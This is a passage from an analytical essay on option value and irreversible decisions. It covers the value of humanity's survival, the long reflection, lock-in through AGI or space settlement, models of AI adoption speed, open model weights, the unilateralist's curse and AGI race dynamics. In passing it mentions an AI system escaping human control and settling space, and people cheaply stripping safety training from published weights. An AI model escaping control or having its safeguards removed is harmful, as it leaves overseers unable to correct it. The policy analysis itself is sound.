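Averages alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The two bad futures are equally likely, so their average value is −200 and people stop a bad future 41 per cent of the time. If every bad future were worth −200, survival would break even once people stopped 25 per cent of them, and at 41 per cent it would be worth 12.8. The averages are misleading because people mostly stop the less harmful future. We therefore need a separate figure for *q*, the chance that someone acts on bad news, for each bad future. A single figure was enough for the building project because it could go wrong in only one way.

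A fairly high average chance of stopping bad futures is therefore not enough to make survival worthwhile. The example does not show that survival is bad, because survival would be worth 9 if the terrible future were worth −250 instead of −350.

The example also assumes that nobody ever ends a good future. Rozendal points out that if a small group could end humanity to prevent a disaster, another small group could do so when the future looked wonderful. If having the option to stop also created more than about a 16 per cent chance of losing the good future, the expected loss would outweigh the 9.4 it adds.

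Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point with their own invented numbers. They suppose that good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future. They also suppose that, after reflection, we would be as likely to care mainly about preventing suffering as to hold a "balanced" view that also values creating happiness.

| What we would value after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
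|---|---|---|
| Mainly preventing suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

Good agents who came to focus on suffering would decide not to settle space, which would change the −10 to 0. Indifferent agents would settle it anyway, so the −100, which lowers the average most, would stay the same. The average of the four figures would therefore rise only from −3.75 to −1.25.

In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07 when they are 90 per cent confident that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9. If those values follow a bell curve centred on zero, being able to stop every bad future would be worth about 0.22. Their model therefore gives the option roughly a third of the value of a perfect one, though the model's inputs are guesses.

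### Making the option more reliable

A defender of the argument can reply that better institutions could increase the chance of stopping a bad future. In his version of the argument, Bostrom already wrote about improving humanity's ability to steer the future and ensuring that a future humanity would be inclined to use its powers wisely. Survival is necessary for this but does not guarantee it.

In the invented example, the value of the institutions depends heavily on which future they improve. If people always stopped the mildly bad future, the value of survival would rise by only 2, to −8.6. If they stopped the terrible future 17 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, it would rise to zero. But elections and independent courts are most useful in a society that is going moderately wrong, and a tyrant abolishes them early. Reforms that help people change course therefore have to work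 before the worst futures begin.

It may be easier to make the terrible future less likely in the first place. Shifting 2.4 percentage points of probability from the terrible future to the good one would be enough for survival to break even. This fits Oswald-Drummond's practical conclusion that some people should work on improving how the future goes if humanity survives, not that anyone should make extinction more likely.

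A reader of Oswald-Drummond's post worried that its title would lead people to think that keeping options open never works. The objection applies only when somebody defends survival by saying that humanity can always stop later. It does not count against the case for keeping a particular choice open for people who will be able to make it.

### Other reasons to want humanity to survive

Someone who gives up the option-value argument can still think that preventing extinction is very important. Extinction in the near future would kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough for most people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz set that reason aside and give several others about the very long run.

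One argument is that powerful people are more likely to aim at what we would call good than bad. Many people want others to be happy, and few want suffering for its own sake. If future agents with good aims spend huge resources on them, while most other agents spend theirs on things that are neither good nor bad, the good futures could be better than the bad ones are bad. This argument is weaker for harm that nobody intends. People developed factory farming because they wanted cheap meat, and the animals suffer just as much as if somebody had intended it. The invented example above assumed that the worst future is much further from zero than the good one. People who disagree about that assumption will disagree about the value of survival, whatever they think of option value.

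Another reason is that if humans die out, something else may settle space instead, such as a species that evolves on Earth later, a civilisation from another planet, or an AI system that humans built and lost control of. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think we should expect to share fewer values with these than with our own descendants. Suppose that Ana, a pessimist, rates human settlement of space at −10 and settlement by others at −20, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that others will settle space if humans die out. Extinction is then worth −8 to her instead of 0, so survival is worse than extinction by only 2. If she thought the chance was above 50 per cent, she should prefer humanity to survive. An optimist may have to value survival less. If Chris rates human settlement at 10 and settlement by others at 5, and also thinks the chance is 40 per cent, he gains 8 from survival instead of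 10.

Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer "wild guesses" about this for people who care only about reducing suffering. They guess that there is a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on helping them. They also assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberate harm. On these guesses, humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it causes. But if that ratio of 40 were below 21 and the other guesses stayed the same, humanity would cause more suffering than it prevents, and nobody has good evidence about which side of 21 the true ratio is on.

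The last reason is less speculative. Most things that could kill everyone are more likely to kill a large part of humanity and leave the survivors in a poorer, more violent world. Efforts to prevent such disasters also tend to promote peace and cooperation between countries, which would help with nearly any later problem.

### The long reflection

The objection to the option-value argument is partly that people may pass a point of no return before they have thought enough. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have popularised a proposal to do that thinking first. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* takes its description of the proposal from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. Humanity would spend a long time, perhaps tens of thousands of years, working out what is ultimately valuable before making an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as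 whether to spread to the stars.

In Ord's version, humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. It would then undertake the long reflection before setting about fulfilling its potential. During the reflection, most people could live ordinary lives without doing philosophy, as long as nobody made the postponed decisions.

Suggested lengths for the long reflection vary widely. Ord wrote of centuries or more, others have suggested thousands of years, and MacAskill has mentioned a million. Many stars will shine for billions of years, so if most of the future's value lies among the stars, even a million-year delay would itself lose little of that value.

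The greater difficulty is keeping the pause going. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000, and practically no chance of lasting a million. For the pause to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come close to that level of reliability. The long stretches of prehistory with little technological change are not a precedent, because nobody then was holding back people who knew how to do more.

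### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) rejects the proposal outright in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He objects that it would require a regime strong enough to stop everyone else from making irreversible choices.

Such a regime might have to be very strong to meet Brauner and Grosse-Holz's condition that not a single group sets off on its own. Suppose 300 groups could each launch settlers, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so against everyone else's wishes. The chance that none did would be only about 5 per cent. Persuasion alone would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to watch the launch sites and be willing to use force.

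Controlling spaceships would be easier than controlling the ordinary choices that also change the world irreversibly, such as how many children to have, which language to raise them in, or which machines to depend on. The shoppers who switched to cars did not intend to close the grocer, and nobody could have singled out one of them as the person to stop. A regime that wanted to keep *every* important question open for thousands of years would have to control such choices too. It would be hard to remove, and its officials would have an obvious reason to say that the reflection was not finished yet. An attempt to avoid irreversible decisions could therefore make the regime itself permanent.

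One response, from the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that the disagreement is really about values. Hanson has described a future that is dominated by computer copies of human brains and contains little of what people value today, and he does not seem to find it undesirable. Someone who isn't trying to make the future good by roughly present human standards will see little point in a long delay meant to achieve that. This may explain why Hanson gives the benefits so little weight, but it doesn't answer his objection. Even someone who cares very much about present human values needs to know who would enforce the delay and how anyone would remove the enforcers afterwards.

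A better answer is to postpone fewer decisions. Governments could ban the settlement of other star systems for a time and leave nearly everything else alone. This would need far less surveillance than a general freeze, because starships are expensive and hard to hide. But people's values and institutions would keep changing in the meantime, perhaps for the worse, which would make it less certain that the reflection would end well.

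Defenders can also point out that leaving everyone free does not keep the future open either. Without rules, whoever reaches a star system first may permanently decide what happens there, and everyone else loses their say. Hanson's objection is strong against halting all change for a million years, but much weaker against banning a few conspicuous acts for a century or two. The shorter ban would also leave much less time to think, though.

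### Losing the option without dying out

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who care about the long-term future have focused too much on preventing existential catastrophe. It criticises Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

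This rule works well if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. It would then hardly matter which of the good futures we got. The article calls this picture Dichotomy and examines three arguments for it:

- Any fairly good civilisation may gradually improve until it is close to the best. But a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change his mind.
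- There may be an upper limit to how good a future can be, so that many pleasant futures come close to it. But even if goodness has a limit, badness does not seem to. A hell with ten times as many victims seems far worse, so bad futures could still differ enormously from each other.
- The best uses of resources may be so much better than the rest that any other future is nearly worthless by comparison. The article is undecided about this claim but doubts that it would establish Dichotomy, for the reason that follows.

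Different groups may divide up the future. If 30 per cent of the available stars went to people who used them as well as possible and the rest went to waste, the future would be worth 30 per cent of the best one. A different division could make it worth 20 or 60 per cent. This looks like the article's strongest argument, because it works even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the others. It also means that the value of many possible futures may lie between that of extinction and that of the best future, and that people today could affect which one happens without changing the risk of extinction.

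The article illustrates what can go wrong with Maxipok by imagining that terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also make the world more uniform and authoritarian for good, which would reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent at all later times. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. The total effect of an action is then

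(change in *P*) × (old *K*) + (new *P*) × (change in *K*).

If the future is worth 100 without the world government, creating one gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 through survival and loses 1 × 5 = 5 through the worse future. Following maxipok would mean creating the world government even though the total effect is −4. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the gain would be 10 and the world government would be worth having. The same calculation applies to a regime built to enforce a long reflection, except that it must also include any improvement the reflection might make to the future.

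Lock-in has so far meant a situation that is very hard to leave, such as reliance on a technology that everyone else already uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely *ever* to leave. It gives two main ways this could happen. The first involves artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Governments grow old and change partly because their officials do. An AGI system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and check its goals against the originals, so if a ruler told it to enforce a constitution, it might do so indefinitely.

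The other way involves space, where the first division of the stars could last more or less forever if a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers. Distance would help the defenders, and they could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

Earlier, less permanent events can matter because they affect who is in charge when lock-in becomes possible. For example, a dictator might seize power that he could hold for only ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI by then.

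According to the article, lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. It gives no number for either, and the claim about space depends on a kind of warfare that nobody has seen. But the mechanisms are plausible enough to weaken the argument for survival further. MacAskill's remark assumed that people who continue to exist can always choose to stop. If lock-in is possible, people could lose that option while everyone is still alive.

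The article suggests two kinds of response. The first is to postpone lock-in, for instance by temporarily banning the settlement of space or by writing treaties that expire unless governments renew them. If later governments are too divided to agree on anything, a treaty with an expiry date ends, while a permanent one continues. The second is to improve whatever does get locked in, by spreading power widely and encouraging moral discussion beforehand.

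These responses can conflict because postponing a decision is not always safer. Suppose the world could now adopt a permanent constitution that would make the future worth 60. If it waits, things are equally likely to go well, making the future worth 100, or badly, making it worth 0 unless people can still adopt the constitution. If the probability that they can is *q*, waiting is worth 50 + 30*q*, which is more than 60 only if *q* is above one third. People who expect to lose control soon may therefore do better to lock in something decent while they can. A commenter on Oswald-Drummond's post similarly says that a lock-in that is not itself good may still prevent something worse.

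### Whose options are they?

So far, "humanity" has meant a single agent that learns, reconsiders and then acts, like the traveller with her refundable ticket. But the traveller gets the refund herself, while someone who helps humanity survive today leaves the later decision to other people, who may want something quite different.

A reader commenting on Oswald-Drummond's post says that the argument works best when an agent is keeping its own options open, and that humanity is a very different agent from any one person. Even a thoughtful civilisation run by humans might punish people who think differently, or accept an enormous risk of suffering for the sake of enormous happiness. The same reader imagines machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips but first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Reflection improves the outcome by our standards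 only if those reflecting start from values we could come to share, or if careful thought leads different people to similar conclusions, a point on which philosophers disagree.

The people who decide whether humanity should continue will also not be neutral. Cultures that discourage having children tend to shrink, so a civilisation that has lasted a very long time will mostly contain people who think it should go on. They may be right, but their belief is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

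The people who hold the option would also probably not be the ones who suffer if nobody uses it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that powerless beings, such as farmed animals or digital minds made to do particular jobs, could greatly outnumber the agents in control. A civilisation could give all its citizens a vote on whether to continue, hold a long and honest debate, and keep every important question open, while the beings with most reason to want a change had no vote. Humanity's survival does not determine who will get to decide, so anyone who wants to preserve options for the sake of those beings has to care about that too.

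## Delaying a powerful technology in order to learn

Decisions about settling space can probably wait, but governments and companies are already deciding how quickly to develop and use AI. People who doubt that a powerful technology is safe often argue for delay, because we can adopt it later but may never be able to get rid of it. This applies the reasoning about the building project to a whole society. The argument is sometimes right, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, and people may learn little about a technology until they use it.

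### How option value became a case for precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Stronger versions would stop an activity until its supporters had shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these stronger versions give no guidance, because there are usually risks both in allowing an activity and in stopping it. For example, banning a pesticide may protect birds but let malaria spread.

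In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defends a narrower principle that relies on option value. When a harm would be irreversible, regulators should be willing to pay something extra to keep the ability to prevent it while they learn more. There is a limit to how much they should pay, as with the traveller's refundable ticket.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask when this reasoning works. They examine whether people should use less of a good that may do damage later, such as fossil fuels, if they expect scientists to learn more about the damage. Better knowledge will help people respond, which makes the future less risky and gives us less reason to make sacrifices for it. But we also have more reason to sacrifice, because people will make better use of whatever we leave them.

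Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. The prospect of learning is a reason for more caution now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. Under the preferences that economists most often assume, a person meets this condition only if she would accept an even chance of doubling or halving her income. Many people would refuse that gamble, and for them the prospect of better science is a reason to take less care now, unless irreversibility outweighs it.

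Gollier and Treich add in *Precautionary principle* that people may dislike risks whose odds they do not know, which could also support precaution. But they warn that interest groups can exploit scientific doubt, for instance to keep out foreign goods.

### Irreversible costs on both sides

Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country that rebuilds its power system cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, so there is also a reason to wait. Robert Pindyck called the lasting reduction in carbon dioxide a sunk benefit of acting early, and the unrecoverable spending a sunk cost.

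Suppose a government can build clean power stations for 30, and there is an even chance that warming will be serious. If it builds now, it prevents all the damage. If it waits ten years, scientists will have settled whether warming is serious, and the government can build only if it needs to. But if warming is serious, emissions during the wait will have done lasting damage of 20, and never building would cost a further 100. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

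| Change | Build now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 |
| The lasting damage is 40 instead of 20 | 30 | 35 |
| The government can resell stations it does not need for 24 | 18 | 25 |
| It can later clean up the early emissions for 5 | 30 | 17.5 |

Waiting is better in the first row because it saves 15 on average by avoiding unnecessary stations and causes only 10 in lasting damage. If the stations were easy to resell, the government should build now. If the emissions were easy to clean up, it would have even more reason to wait.

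If scientists were never going to settle the question, building now would still cost 30, building in ten years would cost 40, and never building would cost 60 on average, so the government should build now. In this example, the prospect of learning therefore justifies *less* caution today.

The economist Charles Kolstad studied both irreversibilities in the 1990s. He pointed out that being unable to take emissions back affects today's decision only if people might later want less carbon dioxide in the air than they could reach by stopping emissions. In his numerical climate model, the money sunk in cutting emissions mattered more, so the prospect of learning favoured somewhat weaker controls at first. Stronger initial controls can be better in models that include abrupt, permanent changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

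Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose a new medicine has a 90 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people a year and a 10 per cent chance of killing 50,000 before doctors notice. Another year of tests would reveal which. On average, the tests would prevent 5,000 deaths, but 9,000 people would die for lack of the medicine. If the medicine might kill 120,000 instead, the tests would prevent 12,000 deaths and be worth the wait. Deaths are irreversible in both cases, so a regulator cannot decide whether to delay just by asking whether a harm is irreversible.

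### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have recently modelled how fast a society should adopt AI, and their answers depend heavily on how they assume people learn about its dangers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also have a disaster in store. If the disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A sector should adopt once

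gain from switching this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In their example these start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, so the loss starts with a weight of 0.5 per cent a year.

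Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so *μ* falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and about 3 per cent after 40. The safest sectors should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous last. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

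A better technology should spread more slowly in this example because its faster growth also makes a disaster worse. If most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. But faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly only in sectors where the damage would exceed what the technology produces, and is a reason to adopt sooner where the damage would be smaller.

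Private companies would adopt the technology too fast because they do not bear all the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxing every sector at the same rate can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while keeping the technology out of high-risk ones until a set date.

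These long delays depend on the assumption that people keep learning about a technology even while no one uses it, which is hard to accept in full. With the slower-growing technology, the formula has no sector adopting for about 18 years, yet people grow steadily more confident during that time. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. But they accept that early use might teach people more, and leave this for later work.

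Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn by doing. In his model, a planner chooses how much of the economy uses AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so the planner must allow some use in that period to learn anything.

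Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period. In the last column, laboratory tests find 80 per cent of harms without anyone using AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
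|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |

If AI has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful, its expected harm slightly exceeds its expected benefit, so a planner who could not learn would reject it. A planner who can learn should try it everywhere if adoption is reversible. She expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, but she can then keep AI if it is safe and drop it if it is not, which is worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585. If adoption is irreversible, she should adopt AI in only part of the economy, because wider use reveals more about its safety but also leaves more of the economy stuck with it if it is harmful. Learning by doing therefore makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist more willing to adopt. If good laboratory tests are available, both should wait before adopting.

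Some harms are easier to find in a laboratory than others. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI may at first discourage students and make them harder to assess, but may later give them personal tuition. A short trial could detect the discouragement but miss the tuition. A social media algorithm could also look harmless in a trial, before millions of people have changed their behaviour in response to it.

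In his Project Syndicate column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His model only weakly supports this advice, because in it a trial in 5 per cent of the economy would find a harm only 5 per cent of the time. A real trial could find harms more often if researchers watched it closely.

Gans also argues that governments should fund several different designs for AI systems. If the dominant design proves harmful and there is no good alternative, people will find it hard to act on what they have learned.

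### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by doing.

In each period of the new model, a company chooses a level of technology, such as the size of its AI systems or how widely it deploys them. It can raise the level or keep it the same, but never lower it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a higher level increases the gain or the loss. People learn more as the level rises and as time passes. The two can interact, since some side effects of a large system may appear only after it has been running for a while.

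The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks. Suppose society and the company would each gain 10 from a good technology, but a bad one would make society lose 10 and the company only 4. Society should go ahead if the chance of a good technology is above 50 per cent, but the company will want to go ahead if it is above 29 per cent.

An adaptive speed limit caps the level the company may reach by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. For example, the regulator might cap a company's largest AI system at 10 units this year and raise the cap to 20 next year if no serious harm appears. The company may stop at 6, and it pays no tax for anything up to the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the cap at the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

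Their first theorem shows that no rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better than a regulator who controls the technology directly. The result of direct control is therefore the most that any rule can guarantee, and the speed limit guarantees at least as much. A company that stays below the cap has had bad news or expects to learn more by waiting. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that holds it back is a good enough reason for society to hold back too.

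Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator will want to keep to its policy. Some other rules offer the same guarantee at the start, such as one that makes it cheaper for the company to go right up to the cap than to stop short of it. Later, the regulator could do better by removing this incentive, so that a company with bad news would stop earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace in this way. The proof assumes the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

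The theorems also assume that a technology that is bad for society is bad for the company too, though less so. They therefore do not cover Acemoglu and Lensman's social media platform, which profits from the disinformation itself. Even if such a company stays below the cap, the result may not be good for society. The theorems further assume that there is only one company and that the regulator can observe what it does and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would monitor it.

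In March 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. According to Business & Finance, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including Acemoglu, and no discernible pause followed. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the call now seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them.

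The second reason is stronger. It counts against anyone who thought a pause was the only way to learn. The lack of harm is weaker evidence, because someone who saw a 10 per cent chance of serious harm would still have expected none. The letter asked for time to develop safety measures as well as to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that this is a separate reason to go slowly, and they show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time.

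### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, is one of the most clearly irreversible steps in AI. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can change the model, switch it off or block a user. Once the company publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, and people with some technical skill can cheaply remove much of the safety training. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

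Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot examine the model fully, a hospital cannot run it without sending data to the company, and users depend on a supplier who may raise prices or withdraw the product. Publishing the weights protects users from this dependence because the company cannot take them back. As with Schelling's commitments, the company gives up an option, and other people can make plans knowing that it is gone.

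Suppose publishing a model would be worth 100 to its users now, or 90 after a year of testing on the company's servers. There is a 5 per cent chance that the published model would also help people do great harm. Testing would reveal 60 per cent of such dangers, and the company would then withhold the model. If the harm would be 300, publishing now is worth 100 − 0.05 × 300 = 85 on average, and testing first is worth 0.97 × 90 − 0.02 × 300 = 81.3. If the harm would be 1,000, publishing now is worth 50 and testing first 67.3. Testing first is better if the harm exceeds about 423.

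Selling access to the model during that year also lets people learn by doing while the company keeps control of it. But customers' use of the model under the company's safeguards may not reveal what criminals could do after removing those safeguards, so the company has to test for that separately.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government not restrict open weights yet, but collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. This keeps the option of restricting later models, but does nothing about weights that companies publish in the meantime.

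A company's caution also achieves less if a rival publishes a similar model. The company's users still lose a year's benefit, but criminals can get what they need from the rival's model.

### When any one of several parties can act

If several well-meaning parties can each take an irreversible step, and each acts on its own judgment, such steps will happen too often, because the most optimistic party decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

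Suppose several laboratories have the same model, and publishing it is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the world. Each laboratory estimates this value and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10. A single laboratory will then misjudge whether publishing is beneficial 16 per cent of the time.

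| Who can publish | Harmful model gets out | Beneficial model gets out | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 16% | 84% | 3.4 |
| Any of five | 58% | over 99% | 2.1 |
| Any of ten | 82% | over 99% | 0.9 |
| Five, by majority vote | 3% | 97% | 4.7 |

If five laboratories can each publish, a harmful model is more likely than not to get out, even though each laboratory is as careful and accurate as the single laboratory. The extra laboratories also make a beneficial model more likely to get out, but one laboratory would usually have published it anyway. A majority vote does best because it uses all five estimates.

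The laboratories could also do better without voting. If each of the five published only when its estimate was above 11, the average value would be 4.3. If only one laboratory favours publishing, it should ask why the other four have held back, since they may have seen a danger it missed.

The curse is weaker when the laboratories make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same tests. It can also block publication. If any one of the five had a veto, a beneficial model would be published only 42 per cent of the time, and the average value would fall back to 2.1.

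### A race in which waiting seems to gain nothing

The five laboratories all want what is best for the world, but rivals that also want to win have another reason to act early. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, and a recent model of the race to build AGI describes an extreme case of this.

In ordinary patent races, enough uncertainty can lead every firm to hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this changes when a failure would ruin everyone. Two countries can each deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each country, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second. The payoffs are

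leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Both lose (1 − *π*)*D* on average, so this term cancels when a country compares leading with following. It prefers to lead whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 8, and a disaster would cost each country 200. A country prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than 10, but it expects a net gain from leading only if the prize is worth more than 60. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 40, the leader expects 32 − 40 − 8 = −16 and the follower expects −40, so each country would rather lead even though it expects a net loss. If a disaster would cost each country 400, the region runs from 10 to 110. A planner who counted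 both countries' losses of 200 would also require a prize above 110.

Tan adds that a country may think its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts the chance that its rival's system is safe at 70 per cent instead of 80, its expected loss would be 60 from following and 48 from leading. It would then prefer to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. A worse disaster would strengthen this motive, so the country that worries most about safety could be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

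The argument compares leading only with following. If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −16. Tan assumes the race is already under way and each country expects the other to continue. But suppose a country thinks its rival will deploy with probability *r* if the country itself waits, and that otherwise neither will deploy. Waiting is then worth −40*r*, which is better than −16 if *r* is below 40 per cent. If the disaster would mean a loss of 400, deploying is worth −56 and waiting −80*r*, so the country should wait if *r* is below 70 per cent. A worse disaster therefore does make restraint easier, unless each side is nearly certain the other will deploy.

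This also weakens Tan's claim that "warning shots" (disasters that fall short of ruin) would not slow the race. A warning shot could slow it by persuading each country that the other had become more cautious. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, but says the model describes countries that have not yet started racing.

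Tan's model also omits much of what a country could gain by waiting, which Tan leaves to later work. Safety in the model improves with time spent on research, but a country compares leading with following only at a single moment. A country that expected another year of research to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 95 per cent would have a strong reason to wait if its rival could not deploy within the year.

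With reliable monitoring, it could find out whether that was so. Tan thinks monitoring would calm the race while both countries were far from AGI, but could make it more dangerous near the end, because a country that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first.

Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could require a deposit that a country would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. In the example, the deposit would have to be 400, twice what one country would lose in the disaster, to make a country wait as long as the planner would. Tan admits that nobody could post such a sum if the disaster were global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help.

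Sharing the prize would also reduce the rush. In the example, promising the loser about 45 per cent of the prize would be enough. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise after gaining an overwhelming advantage.

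## Building the capacity to regulate AI before regulating it

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit and Tan's deposit both assume a regulator that can judge how safe an AI system is and make its developer comply. Some lawyers want governments to build that ability now but hold off on most of the rules. They use option value to support both recommendations, arguing that preparing now gives a government the option of regulating well later and that avoiding detailed rules for now keeps open the option of writing better ones.

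The problem they are trying to solve is older than modern AI. In *The social control of technology*, the historian of science David Collingridge (1980) called it the dilemma of control. To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know about the harm and still be able to change the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harms often become evident only after people have deployed a technology widely and built other things around it. By then, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). The council in the earlier example could easily have refused the supermarket permission to build, but nobody knew then that the grocer would close.

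Collingridge did not expect people to get much better at prediction. He recommended making decisions that people could correct later and finding ways to keep a technology under control even after it was in wide use.

### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their argument has four assumptions:

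1. There is a real possibility that people will develop "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. Since the systems would have military as well as civilian uses, governments will have to oversee them to some degree.
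4. Governments will need years to build the ability to do this well, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month, it would lose little by waiting to do so.

Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, though they have some sympathy with the idea. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will eventually step in. An unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly or incompetently, so companies have their own reasons to want a competent regulator.

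They also reject the strict form of the precautionary principle because, as Sunstein argues, restrictions carry risks too. They doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue the research and AI might itself help prevent a war or a pandemic. Where evidence is lacking, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This rule gives their position weak support, because their first assumption is that AI is comparable to only two earlier events in human history, and past success with ordinary inventions is little evidence of how a third such event would go.

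Their better argument is that writing detailed rules early is a partly irreversible step taken in ignorance, like building power stations before anyone knows whether warming will be serious. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. Laws are also hard to remove once people have organised around them.

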